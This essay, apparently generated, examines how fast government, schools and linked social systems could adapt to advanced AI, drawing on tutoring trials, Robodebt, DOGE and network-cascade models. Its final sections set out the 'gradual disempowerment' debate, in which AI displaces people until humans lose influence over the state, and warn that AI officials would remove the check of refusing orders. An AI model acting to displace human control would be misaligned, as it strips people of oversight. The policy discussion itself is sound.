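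In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded by calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

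A dedicated British AI bill has no such date. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A reasonable argument for that order is that most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, so a British law would reach only part of what they do. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. A compact could be ready in a year and still leave the AI Security Institute dependent on companies' goodwill to see their models, whereas a statute could give it the right to do so.

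### Delays with a purpose

Governments spend some of their time on technical work. Officials have to read thousands of comments, check a draft against existing law, translate it into 24 official languages in the EU, and connect old databases. AI can already do much of this work, and a government that used it well could save months.

Legislators create other delays deliberately. American agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, so that people can prepare. A hearing lets someone who may lose a licence or a benefit speak to someone who can change the decision. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by voting for the change twice, with a general election in between so that voters can remove the politicians who proposed it.

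Faster analysis could safely shorten some public consultation periods. Part of a 60-day consultation is reading time. If a shopkeeper's AI agent noticed a relevant rule on the first day and explained it in plain words, 20 days might be enough for a reply. The rest lets people find allies and change their minds, and AI could make that harder. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. With today's models, anyone could send as many comments, each with its own argument.

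An election is even harder to speed up. If an AI could predict exactly how everyone would vote, a government could cancel the vote and act on the prediction. It would have the same information an election would provide, but voters could no longer surprise it, and nobody could check the prediction. People also need time to see what a policy does before they judge it.

A legislature can also pass a law quickly and review it afterward. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Parliament set most of the Act's powers to expire after two years, with a vote every six months on whether to keep them. Legislatures could pass temporary AI rules like these about as fast as companies release new models. Such rules would suit a clear emergency best, because a firm won't spend heavily to comply with a law that may expire, and governments sometimes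 renew emergency powers out of habit.

### Do institutions fail when information grows?

Brad Allenby, a professor at Arizona State University, expects existing institutions to fail as a singularity approaches. He describes governments and cultures as ways of processing information, and argues that they now face more of it than they can handle. *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity* (Allenby, 2021) gives free speech as an example. The American constitution protects speakers from the government, but private platforms now decide who gets heard. Allenby lists the breakdown of old institutions among the signs that a singularity has begun, but the list includes no measure of breakdown, so it cannot be used to tell a failing institution from a strained one. The American response to the cryptography findings came from a standards agency founded in 1901 and an intelligence agency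 founded in 1952.

People can process little information by themselves, so large societies need ways to simplify the world. Henry Farrell takes this idea from Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and early AI research, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A benefits form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes, so that an official who has never met them can make a decision. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call markets and bureaucracies social technologies. They put large language models in the same class because a model condenses an enormous body of writing into something people can put questions to.

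Every simplification leaves something out, and somebody usually gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse so that the mixture barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI in government to cause similar disputes. AI could translate between the army's jargon and the navy's, or find a useful file in a distant field office, but officials whose careers depended on its reports would learn to write documents that made them look good.

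Farrell and Shalizi's main argument is about conflicting aims. During the Depression, American officials running public work programmes had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and picking projects that would revive the economy. A computer can find the best plan only after somebody makes the political decision of how much of one aim to give up for the other. Farrell and Shalizi also argue that statistical models do well on average and badly on rare cases, whereas a good official can learn from an odd case that a rule needs rethinking. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 weaken this second argument, since they show AI solving problems unlike any in its training data, but the argument about aims holds however capable AI becomes.

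Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier make the opposite case in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They accept Simon's diagnosis but think that AI as good as people at every kind of decision would largely solve the problem. It could work on many cases in parallel, pass information to whoever needed it and treat similar cases alike. (They also warn that such a state might be inscrutable and leave people less free.) Superhuman advice could go further by reducing conflicts between aims. For example, a minister choosing between raising money and protecting poor households might not know of a tax that does both, but a better adviser might quickly find one.

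Governments have often taken a long time to act on good advice. The economist William Vickrey recommended charging drivers to enter crowded city centres in 1959. New York began to do so in January 2025, nearly six years after the state legislature approved the charge and seven months after the governor suspended it at the last moment. Drivers and suburban politicians resisted the charge because they knew what it would do and disliked it. Advice should improve government fastest where a few people decide and already agree on the aim. For example, the nine members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee meet eight times a year to keep inflation near a fixed target, and they could act on a better forecast at their next meeting.

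### AI at work in public agencies

Government offices adopted generative AI quickly. The Government Accountability Office examined eleven American agencies and found that their uses of it rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering a chatbot to its roughly three million staff.

In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. In its own trial over the same months, the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Staff there wrote summaries faster but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. Today's AI agents would do much better with the spreadsheets. Whether the saved time shortens queues depends on a department's managers.

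Some agencies have moved faster than they could check their results. In 2025 a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used AI to identify contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Farrell and Shalizi recall asking someone close to DOGE whether it was dangerous to dismiss so many national security experts. The person replied that human-level AI would arrive in 2026, so the government would not need them.

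Australia automated government decisions on a larger scale without any modern AI. From 2015 to 2019, its welfare agency used a system nicknamed Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost the job and then claimed benefits for six months. The system divided the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and calculated that the person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so the agency demanded money back. This is the kind of simplification that Farrell and Shalizi describe, and it harmed people with irregular work.

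The system could issue demands much faster than people could appeal against them one at a time. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. If an agency uses AI to make decisions ten times faster without speeding up appeals, the same error rate will produce ten times as many mistakes before anyone corrects them. Handling appeals would be one of the best uses of the time that AI saves.

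The American census is an older example of a machine speeding up an institution's work without changing its schedule. Clerks needed most of a decade to process the 1880 census. Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines cut years from the processing of the next one, but the country still counts its people every ten years because the Constitution sets the interval.

### Taxes, officials and soldiers

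In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that comes from pay. If a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from capital, and workers receive 58% of an output of 100, it collects 23.7. If output then doubles while labour's share halves, total wages stay at 58 and capital's income rises from 42 to 142, so the government collects 38.7. Revenue rises by 63% but falls from 24% of output to 19%. If labour's share halves before output grows, revenue drops by 18% just as more people need support.

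In the growing economy, a tax of about 21% on capital income would restore the old share. Such a tax would be politically difficult because capital can move abroad more easily than workers can. Still, states have changed what they tax before, sometimes quickly. About four million Americans paid federal income tax in 1939, and more than forty million did in 1945, many of them through deductions from their pay, which Congress introduced in 1943 to help finance the war.

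No earlier change offers much guidance on governing without human officials and soldiers. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined the protesters instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Mercenaries are only a partial precedent for a force without citizens, because they too could mutiny or go home.

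Human officials can refuse orders, and AI that did their work would remove this check unless its designers built in some way to refuse. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in March 2025 that an executive's command would reach millions of agents unchanged. He noted that this technology was arriving as some Republicans were arguing for much greater presidential control of the executive branch. Some researchers fear that people would lose influence over the state little by little, which they call gradual disempowerment.

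A state could probably replace many of its office workers before its soldiers and police, whose work is physical as well as a matter of judgement, though drones already do part of an army's work. The technology alone does not make either change inevitable. A legislature can require a named person to approve every arrest, eviction or order to open fire, and accept that the state will act more slowly.

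## Education: what could change within one school generation

Most schools are public bodies, so they share the delays of government, and a child also takes about thirteen years to get through school. A singularity could change how teachers teach, what pupils learn, how schools and exam boards certify that learning, and what schooling is for if skilled human work loses its market value. AI has already begun to affect teaching and exams. The curriculum is changing on its usual timetable, and the change in purpose is still hypothetical.

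### Thirteen years of school

A child who started school at five in September 2026 will leave at about eighteen, in 2039. If AI transforms the rest of the economy between 2027 and 2032, this child will be six when the change begins and eleven when it ends, with seven years of school left. A pupil who is thirteen in 2027 would spend the whole transition at secondary school and leave with qualifications designed before it began.

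Even if every school in a country adopted a new way of teaching at once in 2027, the first pupils taught that way from start to finish would leave in 2040. Education therefore could not finish changing within the same five years as other social systems if finishing means producing adults who had the new schooling throughout. It could do so only if finishing means, more weakly, that every classroom uses the new way of teaching.

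Even the weaker standard would be hard to meet. About 9% of England's state-school teachers leave each year. If every teacher were equally likely to leave, 62% of those in post in 2027 would still be there in 2032, so a change over those five years would depend on teachers who trained before it. Curriculums also take years to change. England's latest review began in July 2024 and reported in November 2025, and the government wants schools to start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028. Pupils who start secondary school that month will take their GCSEs, the main exams at sixteen, in 2033.

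Schools can change much faster in an emergency. In spring 2020 governments closed schools to more than a billion children, and many teachers moved their lessons online within weeks. They went back to classrooms when they could, although they still had the technology to teach online. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues later estimated that pupils had lost about a third of a year's learning.

### Edison's forecast and classroom computers

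In 1913 Thomas Edison, who sold films and projectors, told a New York newspaper that "books will soon be obsolete in the public schools". He expected film to change the school system completely within ten years. The historian Larry Cuban found that film, radio and television all disappointed their promoters in much the same way. Most teachers used them occasionally, to liven up lessons they would have given anyway.

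Computers spread much further into classrooms but didn't do much more for learning. In Peru, researchers studied 318 rural schools, some chosen at random to receive laptops from One Laptop per Child, a project that supplied cheap computers to poor countries. After fifteen months, the chosen schools had about one computer per pupil, but their pupils were no better at maths or language than those in the other schools. Free online university courses became the next hope in about 2012, but only a small percentage of the people who enrolled finished one.

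Software for practising maths has a better record. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put its usual benefit at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. A gain of 0.10 would move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 up about four places.

AI might do better because it responds to the individual pupil. A film shows everyone the same thing, and older software can only mark an answer wrong and display a prewritten hint. A language model can find the mistake in a pupil's working and talk it through. Human tutors do this too, and they raise results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil each year. Large programmes have fallen far short of the gains of two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984, which enthusiasts for AI tutoring still cite. Gains of that size would take an average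 pupil past 97% of the class.

### What the tutoring trials found

The best-known early result is a warning from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial ran in autumn 2023 across about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with plain GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld answers, and some without AI. Plain GPT-4 raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%.

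The pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Those who had used the hint version did about as well as the group that had practised without AI, so their 127% improvement during practice reflected roughly no extra learning.

Something similar seems to have happened outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from an American maths platform to compare problems that students can easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. Under supervision, their odds of getting such problems right fell by about a quarter relative to the graph problems.

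Later trials mostly test tools designed for teaching. In Sierra Leone, Google and the organisation Fab AI had teachers build half their maths lessons around a guided version of Gemini for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford include that trial in their November 2026 review of 52 studies. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei that gave every pupil on a five-month programming course the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm also chose each practice problem to suit the pupil. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses and a random draw decided who would start a term later.

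Two trials in the same Tennessee school district tested AI tutors. Oreopoulos and Low spent two years testing Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in remedial maths sessions. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared practice software with and without an AI tutor. In Britain, the company Eedi and Google DeepMind offered pupils a text chat with either an AI or an expert human tutor after each wrong answer (The 74, *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study*, 2026).

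| Trial | Sample | Compared with | Effect on later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils | No AI | 17% lower marks with plain GPT-4; about zero with hints |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 Taipei high-school pupils | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | +0.15 |
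| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Same kinds of course without the new tools | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 pupils in 18 middle schools | Usual remedial maths, often with software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | About 7,000 middle-school pupils | Same software without AI | None overall after a week |
| Eedi and Google DeepMind | 1,179 pupils in ten British schools | Standard on-screen help | None on a broad maths test |

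The best of these results are about as good as those from human tutoring, which would be impressive for something so cheap, but they are uncertain. The university result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59, and it comes from applied maths, data and business courses. Both groups in the Taipei study had the chatbot, so its result measures the effect of how problems were chosen, and nearly all the benefit went to beginners.

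The design of an AI tool matters at least as much as access to it. At the University of Maryland, fifteen professors chosen at random from a group of thirty added an AI assistant developed by the university to their courses. Their students became less engaged and got worse grades, Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Li and colleagues think their trial went better because lecturers built tools for problems they knew their classes had.

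Many pupils don't ask AI tutors for help. In the Khanmigo trial, 96% of pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Pupils learned about as much as they would have from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, though at $15 a year per pupil that was still good value. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more than before. LA School Report describes another programme in which pupils used an AI tutor for two to five minutes a week, when their schools had expected an hour.

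Even an AI that could install itself in a firm overnight couldn't do a pupil's learning for them.

A more capable AI tutor might not solve this. In Eedi's trial, pupils who chatted with a human or AI tutor got 56 to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% for those given standard help. After ten weeks, neither kind of tutor had raised scores on the broad test, and pupils with human tutors did slightly worse than the rest, probably because they covered less material. The AI had already matched the expert tutors, so its ability was not what limited the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, also found no reliable difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and studies that used GPT-4. But both models are now badly out of date, and a tutor that listens, watches a pupil's working and remembers last month's lesson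 might hold attention better. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford brief, warns that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish a trial of it.

Very few studies have tested what pupils remember later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that American undergraduates who studied a topic with AI still knew more about it a week later than those who studied without it. In a small Brazilian trial, 85 business students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with ChatGPT had spent 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the others, and they scored lower. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown a lasting gain.

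AI saves teachers some time. In autumn 2025, 464 teachers in 108 English primary schools took part in a trial of an AI lesson planner. Those with the planner spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the others, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. They used it less as the ten-week trial went on. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, however, pupils whose teachers had an AI assistant became less motivated, although nobody had told the pupils about it, and the pupils of weaker teachers got lower marks.

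### Homework, exams and certificates

Pupils adopted AI faster than schools did. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. In 2025 RAND, a research organisation, found that 54% of American pupils and 53% of teachers of English, maths and science used AI for school. The Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of undergraduates in Britain who used AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in a year.

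A take-home essay is much weaker evidence of a student's ability than it was in 2022. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* tested GPT-4 in 2024 on questions from fifty courses at a Swiss technical university. The model got about two-thirds right, and the paper recommends that some courses return to in-person exams. Many lecturers have already gone back to them. At the University of California, Berkeley, the campus shop's sales of blue books, the paper booklets for handwritten exams, rose by 80% over two academic years. The ACCA, a British-based accountancy body with students around the world, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating.

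The quickest change AI has caused in certification is a return to supervised, handwritten exams. A lecturer can replace an essay with one next term without new legislation. National exams such as GCSEs were mostly supervised already, so they need less change. But an exam can't replace work that doesn't fit into three hours, such as a long research project. A teacher could question each pupil about their project in person, but twenty minutes each for a class of thirty takes ten hours. An AI examiner could hold all thirty conversations at once, if pupils and employers trusted its marks.

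A larger change would come if employers stopped relying on certificates. Economists have argued since the 1970s that a degree raises pay partly because it shows that its holder was already able and persistent. If an AI could measure those qualities in an afternoon, employers would have less reason to wait three or four years for applicants to earn a degree. But such a short test would have to reveal whether someone keeps working when bored, and years of attendance are fairly good evidence of that.

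### What to teach

The pocket calculator is the nearest precedent for a machine that does what schools teach. Cheap calculators arrived in the mid-1970s, and the College Board first allowed them in the maths part of the SAT, the American university entrance test, in 1994. Schools stopped teaching logarithm tables but kept mental arithmetic, because a pupil who can't multiply has trouble with fractions and can't tell when a calculator's answer is absurd. AI may change the teaching of writing in a similar way. Few people will miss the formal covering letter, but pupils who never learn to construct an argument will struggle to judge one written by an AI.

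Guessing which skills employers will need is riskier. In 2014 England made programming compulsory from the age of five. The first children to study it throughout school will leave in 2027, when AI can do most of the routine programming that the policy's supporters had in mind. A curriculum for a child who started school in 2026 has to be useful in 2039. That is a good argument for teaching reading, mathematics and general knowledge, which have kept their value through several economic transformations, rather than how to prompt current chatbots.

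### If qualifications no longer raised pay

Economists usually treat schooling as an investment. Let w(s) be the yearly pay of someone with s years of schooling, and let i be the interest rate. If that person works for a very long time at constant pay, their earnings are worth

V(s) = w(s) · e^(−is) / i

when they start school. This value is highest when its derivative is zero, which gives

w′(s) / w(s) = i

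Another year is therefore worth taking if it raises pay by a larger percentage than the interest rate. Estimates from many countries put the gain at around 9% a year. If people expected an AI boom and real interest rates rose to 11%, as in the earlier calculation, another year of school would no longer pay for itself, even if AI had not yet touched anybody's job. (If wages were growing too, their growth rate would come off the interest rate.)

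The condition depends on the percentage gap between wages, so AI that halved everyone's pay would leave it unchanged. Fees complicate this a little. Suppose a degree takes four years and costs $10,000 a year.

| Situation | Pay without a degree | Pay with a degree | Years of work to recover fees and lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30,000 | $50,000 | 8 |
| All pay halves | $15,000 | $25,000 | 10 |
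| AI replaces mostly graduate work | $30,000 | $33,000 | 53 |
| AI replaces mostly other work | $10,000 | $30,000 | 4 |
| No paid work for anyone | $0 | $0 | Never |

Falling wages could therefore raise or lower university enrolment. In the fourth row, young people have less to lose by studying, as did the American teenagers who stayed in high school when the Depression took away their jobs. The weak hiring of young people in exposed office jobs points more towards the third row, while capable robots would shift the outcome towards the fourth.

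A qualification can suddenly lose its reward, as happened in China when the government abolished the imperial civil service exams in 1905. Ambitious families had educated their sons for these exams for most of thirteen centuries, and now had to find new schools and careers. The economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia found that places where more people had stood to gain from the exams produced more revolutionaries after they were abolished. Education in China soon brought new rewards in business, the army and modern professions, but a singularity might not create any new rewards for education.

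Children under sixteen would mostly keep going to school, since the law requires it and their parents need somewhere safe to leave them. The 2020 closures reminded governments that schools also feed children, notice signs of abuse, and teach children to get along with others their age, none of which an AI tutor does. But if parents no longer had jobs, they would need less childcare, and some would prefer to teach their children at home with an AI. The company of other children would then be a stronger reason to send a child to school than childcare.

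Governments also have political reasons for schooling children. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many governments built mass primary schools to produce obedient citizens, often after civil unrest and before industry needed educated workers. A democratic version of this argument, that voters need to be educated, helped to pass England's Education Act of 1870. It would still apply in a country where nobody worked, as long as people still voted.

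Status might keep universities going too. A place at Harvard would stay scarce however rich everyone became, and families compete for scarce things. For centuries English gentlemen learned Latin and Greek partly because the languages had no obvious commercial use, so knowing them showed that they had time to spare.

It is less certain whether pupils would work hard. In Kuwait, where oil funds salaries, fourteen-year-olds scored 403 in maths in 2019, on an international scale centred on 500. This is weak evidence that easy incomes discourage effort, because Jordan has hardly any oil and scored only 420.

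People learn for pleasure, but no country has tried to persuade every fourteen-year-old to learn algebra for its own sake. Retired people fill language classes and history lectures that will never earn them anything, but they are adults who chose to attend. The English word "school" comes from a Greek word for leisure, but the older precedents are limited to a small upper class, whose sons had tutors and servants and were beaten if they neglected their Greek.

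## How the systems affect one another, and in what order they would change

Social systems depend on one another. A school's budget, for example, comes from taxes, its exams count only if the law recognizes them, and its certificates are worth only what employers will pay for them. These connections are the usual reason for expecting a singularity to change everything together, but they can also delay change in a fast system until a slower one changes.

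### What passes between the systems

Research gives producers new designs, methods and software. Software spreads fastest, since an AI company can release a better model and have a million people using it the same day, while a new battery material needs a factory and a new drug needs trials before anyone can use them. In return, producers supply researchers with chips, instruments and electricity, and customers' needs influence what researchers work on. For example, when offices closed in 2020, the share of new patent applications for technology that supports home working doubled between January and September, according to the Hoover Institution (2021).

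Money moves from profits into research faster than it moves from taxes into schools. Businesses pay for about three-quarters of American research and development, and a company can raise its research budget within months. Lenders can pay for data centres before there are any profits, and they can stop just as quickly if they lose confidence. Governments mostly set school budgets once a year, after legislators have argued over any extra revenue. American school districts also raise nearly half their money locally, mostly through property taxes, so record profits at an AI company in California don't add to a school's budget in Ohio unless politicians decide to move the money.

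Schools affect other systems most slowly, because they do so by supplying workers and officials. If a working life lasts 45 years, new entrants replace about one worker in 45 each year. Ten years after the first pupils with a completely new schooling started work, people schooled that way would make up only about 22% of the workforce. Employers can retrain adults sooner, but most judges and senior officials have spent decades learning their work. Less hiring after school can also shrink the supply of experienced people. If law firms hire fewer graduates in 2026, there will be fewer experienced lawyers to choose judges from in 2046, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

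The law can permit or forbid a change, and regulators can withdraw permission much faster than legislators usually grant it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. New permission can also set off a change that has been technically possible for years. American doctors had the equipment to see patients by video well before 2020, but Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid for such visits only in limited circumstances. The government relaxed the rules in March 2020, and remote visits by Medicare patients rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

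### How tight links make failure sudden

Physicists have a model of what happens when two networks can't work without each other. In Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, the example is a set of power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same station for its power. Every station and computer (a node, in the language of the model) must also stay connected to the main part of its own network. A failure then spreads in steps:

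1. Some stations fail, and their computers stop with them.
2. The losses break the power network into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop, and so do their computers.
3. Those losses break up the computer network, whose links run along different routes. Computers outside its largest piece stop, and so do their stations.
4. The process repeats until nothing more fails or nothing is left.

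Let p be the share of nodes that survive the original failure, k the average number of links each node has within its own network, and S the share still working at the end. If the links are random and the networks are large, the chance that a node has at least one link to the working part of a network is 1 − e^(−kS). For a single network, this gives

S = p · (1 − e^(−kS))

A node in the dependent pair needs such a link in both networks, so the chance enters twice:

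S = p · (1 − e^(−kS))²

Writing u for kS and rearranging gives

p · k = u / (1 − e^(−u))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at u = 1.2564. If p · k is smaller than that, the only solution is S = 0, and both networks fail completely. At the threshold, S is still 1.2564/k, so the working share drops from there to zero in one jump when p · k falls any lower. The single network has no such jump, because its right-hand side, u / (1 − e^(−u)), falls smoothly towards 1 as u shrinks. Its working part therefore shrinks gradually and disappears only when p · k falls to 1.

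With four links per node, the formulas give these results.

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

After a 10% loss, the dependent pair looks almost as sturdy as the single network. Someone who had watched the pair survive several small failures would have little warning of the jump between 38% and 39%.

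Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes lose their protective value when networks depend on each other. In a single network, a few hubs help it survive random failures. In a dependent pair, a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner, much as a large bank's payments might rely on a small software supplier. For the same average number of links per node, dependent networks are therefore more fragile when the links are distributed less evenly. A follow-up, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), reports that the breakdown becomes gradual again if a small enough share of nodes depends on the other network.

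This model describes collapse, not successful reorganisation. Its nodes never switch suppliers, recover or improve how they work. It also doesn't specify how long each step takes, so a cascade of twenty steps could take a second or a year. The model shows how a failure of power or payments could become total, but gives no reason to expect shops, hospitals and ministries to adopt a new technology together.

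Interdependence may even slow reorganisation, because a system that depends on more others is likely to wait longer for all of them to be ready. The loss of one supply can stop a hospital, but a new way of running the hospital needs every supply to be in place. Suppose that AI diagnosis requires a reliable product, trained staff, a regulator's approval and an insurer willing to pay, and that each has an 80% chance of being ready by 2030. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four will be ready by then is only 41%.

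### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. They use this scenario to show what happens when technology changes faster than other social systems. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and engineers test an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

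Political events also speed up in this version. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and 30 new states write constitutions within a year as the European empires dissolve. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

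If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore prefer a version in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the same hundred years, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This has the same effect as asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but the people who have to deal with it do not.

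The missile crisis is a less convincing example than it looks. Soviet ships needed days to cross the Atlantic, and faster research would not have shortened the trip unless somebody had also built faster ships. A tenfold increase in the pace of invention would reduce the time available for some decisions far more than for others. It would put the most pressure on people who have to react to software, such as those defending a bank against an automated attack, and much less on people planning a railway.

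When some systems speed up more than others, slow institutions have to choose between holding a technology back, deciding about it with less thought than they used to, and letting AI make some of the decisions. If many institutions chose to rely on AI, the systems might start to change together after all.

### Would people lose influence everywhere together?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind in 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment". People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they are needed. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has needed people to write songs and tell stories. If AI could fill all these roles, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, even if no machine tried to seize power.

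Losses in one system would then cause losses in the others. Workers without wages can't strike, and they have less money to give to political campaigns. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please them, so it permits more automation. Chatbots and AI-made films and news get people used to the arrangement, so fewer vote against it.

Tom Davidson accepts part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* but thinks its conclusion goes too far. He argues that even if nobody earned a wage, somebody would own the machines and collect the income. Owners could have AI invest for them, and the people with most of the money would still decide which films and news were worth making. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people, who would remain in charge. He guesses that all of humanity losing power while AI did what people wanted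 is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that didn't do what people wanted. He adds that a gradual process gives people time to see the problem and respond with AI's help.

Kulveit answered in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to protect it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. People could likewise own an economy in name while AI ran it. Kulveit also thinks Davidson has the relationship between culture and consumer choice backwards, because culture forms the preferences that people later act on as customers. Another commenter objected to the royal example because English kings lost their power through a civil war, a beheading and a revolution,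 rather than quietly and gradually.

Davidson's most useful objection is that mutual reinforcement could also keep conditions good for people. Today voters protect wages, and people with wages can support newspapers and parties that protect the vote. Links between the systems strengthen whatever is already happening, so they alone can't explain why conditions would get worse. A co-author of the original argument replied that competition would make them worse. A company or country that hands over more control to AI may win in the short run, and its rivals then have to do the same or fall behind. This is plausible for armies and trading firms, but less so for primary schools.

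In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument leaves out resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Skilled professionals who lose their jobs may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and welfare systems differ. His "social singularity" is an abrupt break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, whether or not one arrives. If he is right, politics, like share prices, could change before AI can do most jobs.

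Much of this dispute depends on law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero once it no longer depends on them, so trade alone won't protect human interests. It allows one exception, for laws that still bind after people have lost their bargaining power. Such laws would be easier to pass while firms and governments still need people.

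The argument gives a good reason to think that a loss of influence in the economy would eventually affect politics and culture, but it includes no estimate of how long that would take. The delay could be two years in one country and forty in another.

### What happened in spring 2020

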